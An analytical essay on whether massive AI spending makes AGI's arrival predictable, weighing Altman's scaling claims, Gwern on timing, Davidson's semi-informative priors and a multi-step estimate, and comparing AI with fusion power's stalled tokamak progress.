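# Does Heavy Investment Make AI Progress Predictable? The Argument and the Funded Technologies That Stalled

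## The argument from investment

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Many AI researchers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it does only one task. A system would qualify if it could do an office's accounts, handle a contract dispute and work with unfamiliar software as well as a competent employee, for no more than the employee would charge.

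People disagree widely about when such a system will exist. The leading AI companies meanwhile spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and a common argument takes the spending itself as grounds for expecting success. In plain steps:

1. AGI is possible. The human brain is a physical system that does cognitive work, so a physical system can do it.
2. The rewards for building it are very large.
3. Because of the rewards, money, computing power and talented people keep flowing in.
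4. With so many people at work, somebody tries each promising approach, and somebody tries new ones when the old ones fail.
5. So, barring a war, a ban or some similar interruption, somebody will build AGI, although nobody can name the date.

Someone can consistently be sure of an outcome without knowing its date. Suppose each year of effort has the same chance *p* of success. The chance of still having failed after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *p* is 5%, success becomes more likely than not after 14 years. If *p* is 0.5%, that takes 139 years. The argument is consistent with both numbers because it doesn't specify *p*.

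The argument works only if *p*, the yearly chance of success, doesn't fall too quickly. If *p* is 10% in the first year and halves each year after that because the easy ideas run out, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%. The effort also has to last, and investors can stop funding it.

### Three claims that travel together

The dispute involves three claims, which supporters and opponents tend to treat as one. The performance claim is that more input improves measured performance. The arrival claim is that somebody eventually reaches the stated goal. The date claim is that somebody reaches it by a given year.

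A runner who trains for more hours will usually run a faster mile, so her training diary is good evidence that she will improve. It is much weaker evidence that she will ever run a four-minute mile, and weaker still that she will do so by next summer. To predict whether she will reach four minutes, she needs to know how far she is from that time and whether she can keep improving until she gets there. To predict when, she also needs to know how fast she is improving and whether she will have enough free time to keep up her training.

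The reverse inference is just as weak, because a missed date doesn't show that the technology will never arrive. But forecasters who keep missing dates deserve less trust about whether it will arrive, too.

Much of the confusion comes from treating four things as one, though people can observe each separately. Fusion power, the attempt to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does, illustrates the differences between them as well as AI does.

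| | Meaning | In fusion power | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What people spend | Research budgets, test reactors, physicists | Money, chips, data, engineers |
| Performance | What a technical measure shows | Energy released for each unit of heating energy | Score on a test of mathematics or programming |
| Goal | The stated target | A working power station | AGI |
| Use | Paying use at scale | Electricity that customers buy | Subscriptions, and work that firms pay for |

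Technical success and commercial success don't always occur together. AI already has paying customers, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI, and an inventor can reach a technical goal but find no customers.

### Altman on spending and intelligence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summarized the performance claim in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to ...". He was referring chiefly to data, training compute and inference compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast the chips perform them. Inference compute is the computation needed each time someone uses the finished model.

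If intelligence is *I* = *k* log₁₀ *R*, where *R* is resources and *k* is a constant, then every tenfold increase in *R* adds the same amount, *k*. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion brings the same improvement as going from $10 billion to $100 billion, but the second step costs ten times as much. Steady improvement therefore requires resources to grow by a constant factor each year. If they grew by a fixed sum instead, the yearly gains would shrink.

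Altman added that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He based this on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Even as evidence about performance, these laws are limited, because a model's error in predicting text does not directly measure its ability to do a job.

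His remaining observations are economic. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token (a fragment of text), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than his stated rate, which would give a fall of about thirtyfold over a year and a half.

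Altman then asserted that the social and economic value of intelligence rises super-exponentially as intelligence rises linearly. Step 3 of the argument depends on this claim. Under the logarithmic rule, each further unit of intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the last, so investors will keep paying only if the value of each unit rises at least as fast. Altman offered no measurement to show that it does, but he still concluded that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

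Even if all of this is right, it does not show that AGI will arrive, because nobody has identified the point on the logarithmic scale that corresponds to AGI. Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and described it loosely as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The formula also does not give a year. Altman does write in the essay that by 2035 anyone should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. But that prediction, which he softens with "should", also depends on future spending and on how useful the resulting models are, and the logarithm does not predict either.

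### Right about the thing, wrong about the year

In *Timing Technology*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that forecasters often see correctly that a technology is possible and that people will want it, but get the timing wrong by years or more. Gwern starts with a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the projects and expectations of the MIT Media Lab. Three decades later, Gwern judged its predictions remarkably accurate, but few of the people who had made them got rich, because they had moved a little too early or too late.

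Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could see a working videophone, but the device failed so badly that it became a standard example of engineers misreading the public. People supposedly didn't want to put on make-up before answering a call. Nearly fifty years later, in 2012, Gwern watched an aunt chat by video with her daughter half a continent away on an ordinary iPhone. On Gwern's account, the early videophones more likely failed because they weren't good enough.

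Virtual reality (VR) stalled despite heavy investment, according to Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers. In an interview Gwern cites, Lanier recalled that companies had tried for years to make a consumer headset. He thought they had probably spent more, adjusted for inflation, than Facebook paid for the headset maker Oculus in 2014 (about $2.3 billion). They failed, and Lanier blamed the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. No VR research project, however ambitious, could have removed that obstacle. Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus, believed that somebody could have built his headset for about $500 by mid-2008, but nobody was paying attention. If both men are right, companies invested before the parts were ready and had lost interest by the time they were.

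AI has a similar episode. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1969 poll in which most of his colleagues expected AGI in 10 to 100 years, between 1979 and 2069. They also largely agreed that hardware was not the chief obstacle. Gwern argues that the later success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, shows how wrong they were about hardware, and estimates that computing power fell short by a factor of a million or more. The ninety-year range is too wide to be much of a prediction, but the mistake about the bottleneck is more instructive, because it means even a generous research budget would probably have gone to the wrong things.

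This arguably helps the argument from investment today, because AI companies are now paying on a huge scale for the computing power that was missing in 1969. The VR laboratories could not do the same for cheap displays. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, found that hardware makes up 47–67% of the cost of developing a leading model, with research staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. But the next bottleneck may be something chips do not fix, and the people closest to the work may again be slow to notice.

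Gwern also gives a reason to think step 4 is broadly sound. The first person to try an idea at the right moment may take the whole market, so entrepreneurs keep trying it in case conditions have just become good enough. Gwern compares this to Thompson sampling, a rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. A gambler following the rule picks each slot machine with a probability equal to the current estimate that it is the best one. The gambler picks a losing machine less and less often, but the chance of picking it never reaches zero. Failed technologies likewise get fewer attempts over time, but somebody usually tries again, and whoever does so once the missing part has become cheap looks like a genius. If so, the arrival claim can be true of many technologies even though nearly every date claim about them is false.

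Long-running trends are a partial exception. In Gwern's view, a trend such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, can let a patient funder judge timing to within a decade or so. That precision is useless to a start-up with eighteen months of cash, but it would be quite good for estimating when AGI might arrive.

The examples are weak evidence because smartphones, videophones and VR headsets were all eventually built. Ideas that visionaries loved but nobody made work are harder to recall, and Gwern warns of this survivorship bias when discussing companies. Brand's book is better evidence because he wrote it before the outcomes were known, but Gwern's assessment of it is a reader's impression rather than a count of successes and failures.

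### The fusion comparison

Sceptics cite fusion as a counter-example. In the strongest version of their comparison, we should expect fusion before AGI. Physicists know the laws that govern fusion, much of the field has agreed on a design, and governments have committed tens of billions of dollars, yet fusion still does not supply anyone's electricity. AGI has no comparable theory of what has to be built and no agreed blueprint, and its largest projects cost tens of millions. Sceptics conclude that AGI must be at least as far away.

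The premise about money no longer holds. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in 2023.

Even when the numbers were smaller, people often wrongly compared the cost of a whole fusion machine (usually ITER, the international test reactor under construction in France) with the cost of training one AI model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work, most of which a fusion project's budget would surely include.

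The sceptic's other two premises do not depend on funding. One is that the physics of fusion is known, so engineers can calculate what a reactor must achieve, which is very hard. Nobody can make the same calculation for AGI. But not knowing how hard AGI is should widen the range of plausible dates in both directions, so it is a strange reason to expect AGI to arrive after fusion.

Most of the agreement about the blueprint concerns performance. Many physicists are confident that a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the hot fuel, can release more energy than its heating puts in. There is much less agreement about whether a power station built around one could sell electricity at a price anybody would pay. Blueprints are also a poor guide to what gets built. Nazi Germany planned a railway across Europe with rails three metres apart, and it was never built even though it needed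 no dramatic new technology.

Budgets are also problematic as evidence, because the people who set them have not measured how difficult the goal is. Fusion's public funding reflects what politicians found worth supporting, and AI's private funding reflects what investors expect to earn. This objection applies equally to sceptics who cite fusion's billions and enthusiasts who cite AI's.

The comparison is therefore strong against anyone who infers a date from a budget. How much it hurts the arrival claim depends on whether fusion has stalled, is late, or both. A technology is stalled if its technical measure stopped improving for a decade or more, and late if the measure kept improving but the technology missed its target date by a decade or more. Only a stall gives reason to wonder whether the technology will arrive at all. A technology can be both if it stops improving for a decade, then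 starts improving again and misses its date.

### Choosing the cases

One counter-example can't show how often heavy investment pays off. To estimate that, a forecaster wants a base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. If a builder finished three of his last ten kitchens on time, his base rate for finishing on time is 30%.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to make a forecast, and most of the disagreement is about which set to use. A customer planning a new kitchen could look at this builder's kitchens, all kitchens in the town, or every kind of home renovation, and each choice gives a different estimate. AGI can similarly be classed with grand scientific projects, software products, or earlier promises about AI, so a forecaster who is free to choose the class can get nearly any answer.

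A fair comparison must at least include programmes that ended differently. The atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes met their goals. Fusion and self-driving cars ran well past their promised dates. Some earlier approaches to AI stalled and lost their funders. Computer chips and solar panels kept improving for decades, so they can help show what steady progress depends on. Comparing these cases can show what the successes had in common, but it cannot supply a base rate of success, because choosing cases by their known outcomes also determines the share of successes. Estimating a base rate requires a list of technologies compiled without looking at how they turned out.

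## How likely a seriously pursued technology is to arrive

Nobody has a complete list of projects as ambitious as AGI, including the failures, so nobody can count how many succeeded. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), which Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tries to estimate the probability of AGI from more limited evidence. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a research field. Once a year, this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but not what existing AI systems can do.

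Davidson's central estimate was that the recluse, at the end of 2020, should give AGI about an 8% chance of existing by the end of 2036. Other assumptions he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. He meant this as a prior, a probability to hold before looking at the detailed evidence. It suits the argument from investment because the recluse knows the inputs to AI research but nothing about AI's performance.

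### A rule for learning from failure

The estimate starts with a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If a new colleague has been late on each of her first three days, the rule gives her a one in five chance of being on time tomorrow.

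With each year since 1956 as a trial, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But it also implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, so Davidson generalised the rule. His version has four inputs:

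- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard the goal looked before anyone had tried. Laplace's value is one half.
- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly to hold that first estimate. If it is 1 in 100, fifty failures lower it to 1 in 150 with one virtual success, but to 1 in 600 with a tenth of one. Davidson mostly used one.
- The start date is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
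- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt, such as a year of work or a given increase in computing power.

With one virtual success and first-trial probability *f*, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(1/*f* + *n*). The chance that all of the next *m* trials fail is a product of *m* fractions in which almost everything cancels, leaving (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1). So the chance of at least one success is

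*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The first-trial probability matters most, and it has to come from somewhere other than AI's own record. Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability, per year | Relevance, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Highest |
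| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About 10 pursued, with fewer than 0.5 expected within ten years | Below 1/100 | Weak |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Moderate |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Each unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a year | About 1/170 | Lowest |

He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. That makes success more likely than not after 299 years, with a 25% chance in the first century. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. He found mathematical conjectures, the class with the best data, the least relevant.

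### AI and fusion by the calendar

Each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, which makes 65 failures, and there are 16 more trials from 2021 to the end of 2036. The formula gives a probability of 16/(300 + 65 + 16 − 1), or 16/380, which is 4.2%.

The 65 failures make little difference. Without them, the chance of success in 16 years would be 16/315, or about 5.1%. Someone who initially expects a project to take centuries learns little from decades of failure. Davidson concluded that AI's long record of failure can't by itself justify a very low estimate. A sceptic whose estimate is much below 5% needs some other reason to think AGI is extremely hard.

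The same formula can be applied to a fusion power station. If the count starts in 1951, there were 70 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of success by 2036 is 16/385, which is also 4.2%. Davidson did not calculate the fusion figure, which applies his first-trial probability of 1/300 to a different technology. Raising that probability to 1/50 gives 12.3% for AGI and 11.9% for fusion.

Elapsed time therefore can't settle the dispute between people who cite AI's funding and people who cite fusion's. Fusion researchers' published dates are separate evidence, as is the difference in what people know about the two problems.

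### Counting effort instead of years

To account for investment, Davidson redefined a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever put into AI. He used percentages because he didn't know how much effort AGI would take, even to within an order of magnitude.

There is also an economic argument for this. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, technology improves at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. If *φ* is below 1, as the record of twentieth-century research suggests, *A* is proportional to a fixed power of all the research ever done, so each 1% rise in total research raises *A* by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumed that each such rise has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

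He set the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same result as before. AI was growing faster, at about 11% a year by his preferred estimate, which was based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. Other sources suggested anything from 3% to 21%. At 11%, AI gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as an ordinary field, so its 65 years of failure count as about 161 ordinary years and the next 16 as about 40. The chance by 2036 becomes 40/(300 + 161 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

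Suppose the number of fusion researchers had been constant since 1951 and stayed constant until 2036. Their total effort would rise by only 23% between 2020 and 2036, an increase that takes an ordinary field about five years. On the same assumptions as for AI, the chance of a fusion power station by 2036 would fall to about 1%. The real fusion workforce was not constant, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that the rule's estimate depends much more on the growth in effort than on its size. Going from 100 researchers to 200 has the same effect as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

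The third version defines a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To convert between research and computing, Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing.

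On Davidson's central inputs, AGI becomes more likely than not when the computation used in training is about 27 tenfold increases above what a dollar bought in 1956. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was almost 18 tenfold increases above that baseline. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run then cost $100 million, it would be 3.3 tenfold increases above GPT-3, and the chance of AGI would be 7%. If it cost $100 billion, it would be 6.3 above, and the chance would be 12%.

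He averaged this with more speculative estimates based on biology. One gave even odds of AGI once a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years, about 10²⁴ operations. Another used the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. He didn't literally believe either, but together they raised the central figure for computing to 15%.

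| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting inputs therefore multiplies the estimate by two to four. To get his overall figure of 8%, Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned a higher probability to success by 2020.

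The formula assumes eventual arrival, so none of this tests that claim. The yearly chance of success falls as failures accumulate, but so slowly that the overall chance still approaches 100% as *m* grows. The only doubt about eventual arrival comes from the 10% chance of impossibility, which Davidson chose by intuition.

When the model counts researcher-years, "eventually" can mean a very long time unless the effort keeps growing. In one of his examples, the AI workforce grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays the same size, and the chance of no AGI is still 41% after 1.2 million years of work. Step 3 of the argument from investment is that money and people keep flowing in, but on this model a steady flow is far from enough.

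### What the growth since 2021 does to the estimate

Davidson calculated in advance that five more years without AGI, through the end of 2025, would lower his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The calendar version falls from 4.2% to 2.9%. But the 4.6% depends on input forecasts he made in 2021, and training compute has grown much faster than the lowest of them.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 took, or 3.2 tenfold increases. Davidson's $100 million scenario allowed for 3.3 tenfold increases by 2036, so AI companies reached nearly that total in five years.

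Faster growth means that more trials have already failed, which counts slightly against AGI. In the version of the compute rule without the biological estimates, the chance that the next tenfold step succeeds falls from about 1 in 45 to 1 in 48. But if growth continues at the same pace, many more trials will fit in before 2036, which raises the chance of AGI by then. The following figures apply that rule to the new starting point and are not Davidson's.

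| Growth in the largest training run from mid-2025 to 2036 | Further tenfold steps | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace as since 2020 | About 7 | 13% |
| Half that pace | About 3.6 | 7% |
| Only as far as his middle forecast ($1 billion for the largest run) | About 1 | 2% |

The boom has therefore raised the chance of AGI by 2036 only if it continues. If companies have just done early what Davidson expected them to do by 2036, most of the trials have already happened and the estimate is lower than before.

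I would put less weight on any of these figures than on evidence of how capable AI systems have become. Davidson deliberately left this evidence out, though he acknowledged that some people would consider it the most important. His method treats a year with a system that can barely write a sentence the same as a year with one that can do most of a programmer's job, because both are years without AGI. He also noted that the method is less useful when a forecaster can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. There is therefore less reason to rely on the prior as measurements of AI's performance become more reliable.

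### Objections to the model

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a generally favourable review, finds that the reference classes and the upward adjustments for research and computing do most of the work, and that a different choice of classes would change the answer a great deal. Davidson wouldn't dispute this. (The review gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is his calendar-year estimate for 2036, and the correct figure is 1/300.)

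Other readers reject the idea of a "first trial" altogether. An inventor in ancient Greece had no chance of making an electric light bulb. By the early nineteenth century inventors could make crude electric lights, and by the time Thomas Edison was testing one plant fibre after another for his filament, each test had some chance of success. On this view, a technology's chance of arriving stays close to zero for a long time, then rises steeply once the prerequisites are in place. These readers therefore object to a model that treats 1957 as at least as promising as 2020.

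Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it hardly affects the result. He built alternative models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that success is very unlikely in the early years. When he kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The estimate rises because the probability removed from the early years moves to later ones.

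I think this answers the objection for the recluse, who has no idea how many achievements remain and so can't rule out that there is only one. It doesn't help someone who knows that several are missing. With Laplace's generous starting point of one half, Davidson found a 20% chance by 2036 if one independent achievement remained, 4% if two did and 0.8% if three did. The critics actually disagree with him about whether anyone can say what is missing.

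Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected from the other direction when Davidson presented the work in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Sempere was tempted to keep Laplace's original rule because the Dartmouth organisers had expected a significant advance from ten people in one summer. He also suspected that Davidson was counting the same evidence twice. We know AGI is "highly ambitious" partly because decades of work haven't produced it, so a low first-trial probability may already reflect the failures that the formula then uses to lower the estimate again.

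Davidson conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range, which would make his estimates too low. But he thought AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all work. He also showed that the high initial probability in Laplace's rule can lead to a lower forecast after years without AGI. Suppose the recluse began with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and an 80% belief in Laplace's rule. The rule made AGI by 2020 so likely that its absence raises the belief in impossibility to 92% and leaves a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's, the belief in impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

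### Multiplying the steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed the steps that still have to happen before transformative AGI arrives. They set a harder target than Davidson's, requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour. They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

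| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
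| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. For comparison, Davidson's calendar-year formula gives AGI, in his sense, about a 6% chance by 2043.

Listing the steps makes it easy to see where one disagrees, but multiplying many probabilities compounds any consistent error. Ten steps at 90% each give an overall probability of 35%, while ten at 80% give 11%. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious at each step, perhaps because no single step feels certain, ends up with an estimate that is far too low.

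The steps also tend to succeed together. If researchers found the algorithms and a fast way to train them, investors would have strong reasons to pay for chips, power stations and robots, so the later steps should be much more likely than they look today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did condition each estimate on the previous steps, but this is hard to do fully by intuition. If the probability for running costs is raised from 16% to 50%, and those for learning speed and chip production to 80% each, the product rises to 4.3%, more than ten times the original figure. Leaving out robots, which purely cognitive AGI doesn't need, raises the original figure only to 0.7%.

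A list can also leave out alternative routes. Companies might cut running costs with better algorithms instead of better chips, and AGI might still arrive before 2043 even if a war in the 2020s delayed it.

The deadline is still seventeen years away and none of the ten steps is settled, but events have changed the odds of some. Spending on the scale of Anthropic's makes a large expansion of chips and power more likely than it looked in 2023, although higher spending doesn't show how many more chips the factories can make. The price of a given level of AI has also fallen quickly. This makes the step given a 16% chance more likely but doesn't complete it, because that step concerns the cost of a system that can do the whole job.

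Nothing has derailed the field so far either. Together, the five derailment steps gave a 38% chance that progress would continue uninterrupted to 2043. If the risk is spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance is now about 44%, because three years have passed without a derailment. The low total depends mostly on the technical steps, especially running costs.

### Counting the forgotten projects

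All eleven examples in Davidson's most relevant reference class succeeded, a flaw he pointed out himself. He tried to allow for this in his conservative estimate, but nobody knows how large the allowance should be.

Suppose that 100 ambitious projects began in the same decade and 20 of them succeeded. Fifty years later, people remember 15 of the successes and only 5 of the 80 failures, so anyone working from memory will estimate a success rate of 75%. A sceptic who collects notorious disappointments might end up with 12 failures and 1 success, a rate of 8%. Every case on both lists is accurate, but adding more famous cases won't correct either estimate, because a project's fame depends on how it turned out.

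The same bias affects estimates of timing. A list of finished projects leaves out those still under way, which tend to be the slower ones. The median of 75 years therefore underestimates the median for all such projects, some of which will never finish.

The remedy is to use a list written before the results were known. Davidson suggested testing his method against what people in 1920 expected of the twentieth century. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, and it has since been scored. The list included home computers and pocket telephones, as well as months-long human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

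In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright found that fewer than half of the forecast technologies he assessed had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Albright attributed the difference largely to sustained trends in computing, where performance rose and costs fell for decades. This fits Gwern's exception for long-running trends.

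Albright's result somewhat supports optimism about AI, since AI runs on computers and benefits from the same trends. But the computing forecasts that succeeded mostly described cheaper and more widespread versions of existing machines. In Davidson's terms, a success rate just under half in 33 years corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 34 in the first year, nearly nine times his figure for AGI. Most of that gap is probably because the average item on the list was much easier than AGI. I'd use the list to compare fields, not to estimate the probability of AGI.

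The consultancy Gartner describes new technologies as following a "hype cycle", in which expectations soar, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people find real uses. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) traced breakthrough technologies over time and found that only about a fifth went through the whole cycle. It estimated that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

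A slump is a bad sign on average, but four in ten technologies recover from one, which is far too many to assume that a slump is permanent. The estimate concerns expectations and adoption, and a technology's performance can keep improving after its publicity fades. The estimate also counts a technology as never recovering if it had not recovered by 2024. A similar count in the 1990s would have included the videophone in that group.

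## Fusion power

A first fusion power plant would probably burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, they produce a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy released, and a neutron, which carries the rest. The helium nucleus has an electric charge, so magnets can hold it in the fuel, which it helps keep hot. The neutron escapes, and the plant would stop it in a thick wall and use the resulting heat to drive a turbine.

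Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse often enough for fusion power only at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and it would cool at once if it touched a solid container. A tokamak uses magnets to keep the plasma away from the walls, usually for seconds. In inertial confinement, lasers crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that some of it fuses before the pellet flies apart.

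### What a power plant must achieve

In 1955, John Lawson of Britain's atomic energy laboratory calculated the conditions for a useful fusion reactor by comparing the power that fusion releases with the power that the plasma loses. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) retraces his reasoning.

Fusion releases power at a rate of *n*²⟨*σv*⟩*E*/4 per cubic metre, where *n* is the density of nuclei, *E* is the energy from one reaction, and ⟨*σv*⟩ is a reaction rate that depends on the temperature *T*. Heat leaks out at 3*nT*/*τ* per cubic metre, where *τ* is the confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would stay hot if the heating stopped. At the temperatures that matter for a reactor, the reaction rate grows approximately as *T*². The ratio of fusion power to leakage is therefore proportional to *nTτ*, which physicists call the triple product.

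A high triple product is necessary but can be misleading. Engineers can trade density against confinement time, but a dense plasma that is too cold will hardly fuse, however long it lasts.

Scientific gain, or *Q*, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into heating the fuel. Physicists call *Q* = 1 scientific breakeven. In a magnetic machine, *Q* rises at an increasing rate as the plasma improves, because the helium nuclei supply more of the heating. If fusion power is *r* times the leakage and radiation is negligible, then *Q* = 5*r*/(5 − *r*). Raising *Q* from 1 to 20 requires only about a fivefold increase in the triple product. At *r* = 5 the plasma heats itself and *Q* is infinite, a state called ignition.

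A plant at *Q* = 1 would consume far more electricity than it made. Suppose it puts 50 megawatts of heat into the plasma with equipment that is 50% efficient, so it draws 100 megawatts of electricity. Fusion adds another 50 megawatts of heat. A turbine that converts 40% of the resulting 100 megawatts into electricity produces 40. At *Q* = 4, the plant generates just enough electricity to power its heating equipment. At *Q* = 20, it has 320 megawatts left after heating, some of which must run its magnets and pumps.

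Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a *Q* of about 20 or more with magnetic confinement and 100 or more with inertial confinement. Inertial confinement needs a higher *Q* because its lasers waste more electricity. If a laser turns a tenth of its electricity into light, the plant needs a *Q* of 24 just to power the laser.

Besides achieving gain, a plant has to make its own tritium from lithium, survive years of neutron damage, and run reliably enough to sell power at a competitive price. The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA)'s *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) listed 21 areas of remaining work, 17 of which concerned engineering rather than physics. More than a year after a laser experiment had passed *Q* = 1, Victor Gilinsky argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that nobody yet knew whether controlled fusion could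 do useful work.

### A trend that stopped

Soviet physicists announced in the late 1960s that their tokamak held heat much better than other designs, and laboratories in other countries rushed to build their own. For the next 25 years or so, tokamaks improved at a pace comparable to Moore's law. The figures below come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), which collects results from published experiments.

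| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Compared with 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 160 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1,200 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6,000 |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 30,000 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 40,000 |
| 2021 | JET, Europe | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 11,000 |

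The triple product doubled about every twenty months between 1969 and 1995. No tokamak has since beaten TFTR's result. (Wurzel and Hsu date that result to February 1995 in their data but to 1996 in their text.) The tokamak record for gain dates from October 1997, when JET, the Joint European Torus in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of 0.63.

A forecaster in 1995 could have treated this as the kind of long-running trend that Gwern considers a fairly reliable guide to timing. ITER, the international test reactor, is designed for a triple product up to nine times TFTR's. At the average pace since 1969, somebody would have reached that level by about 2001, or by about 2006 at the slower pace after 1978. ITER's managers now expect to begin running it on deuterium and tritium in 2039.

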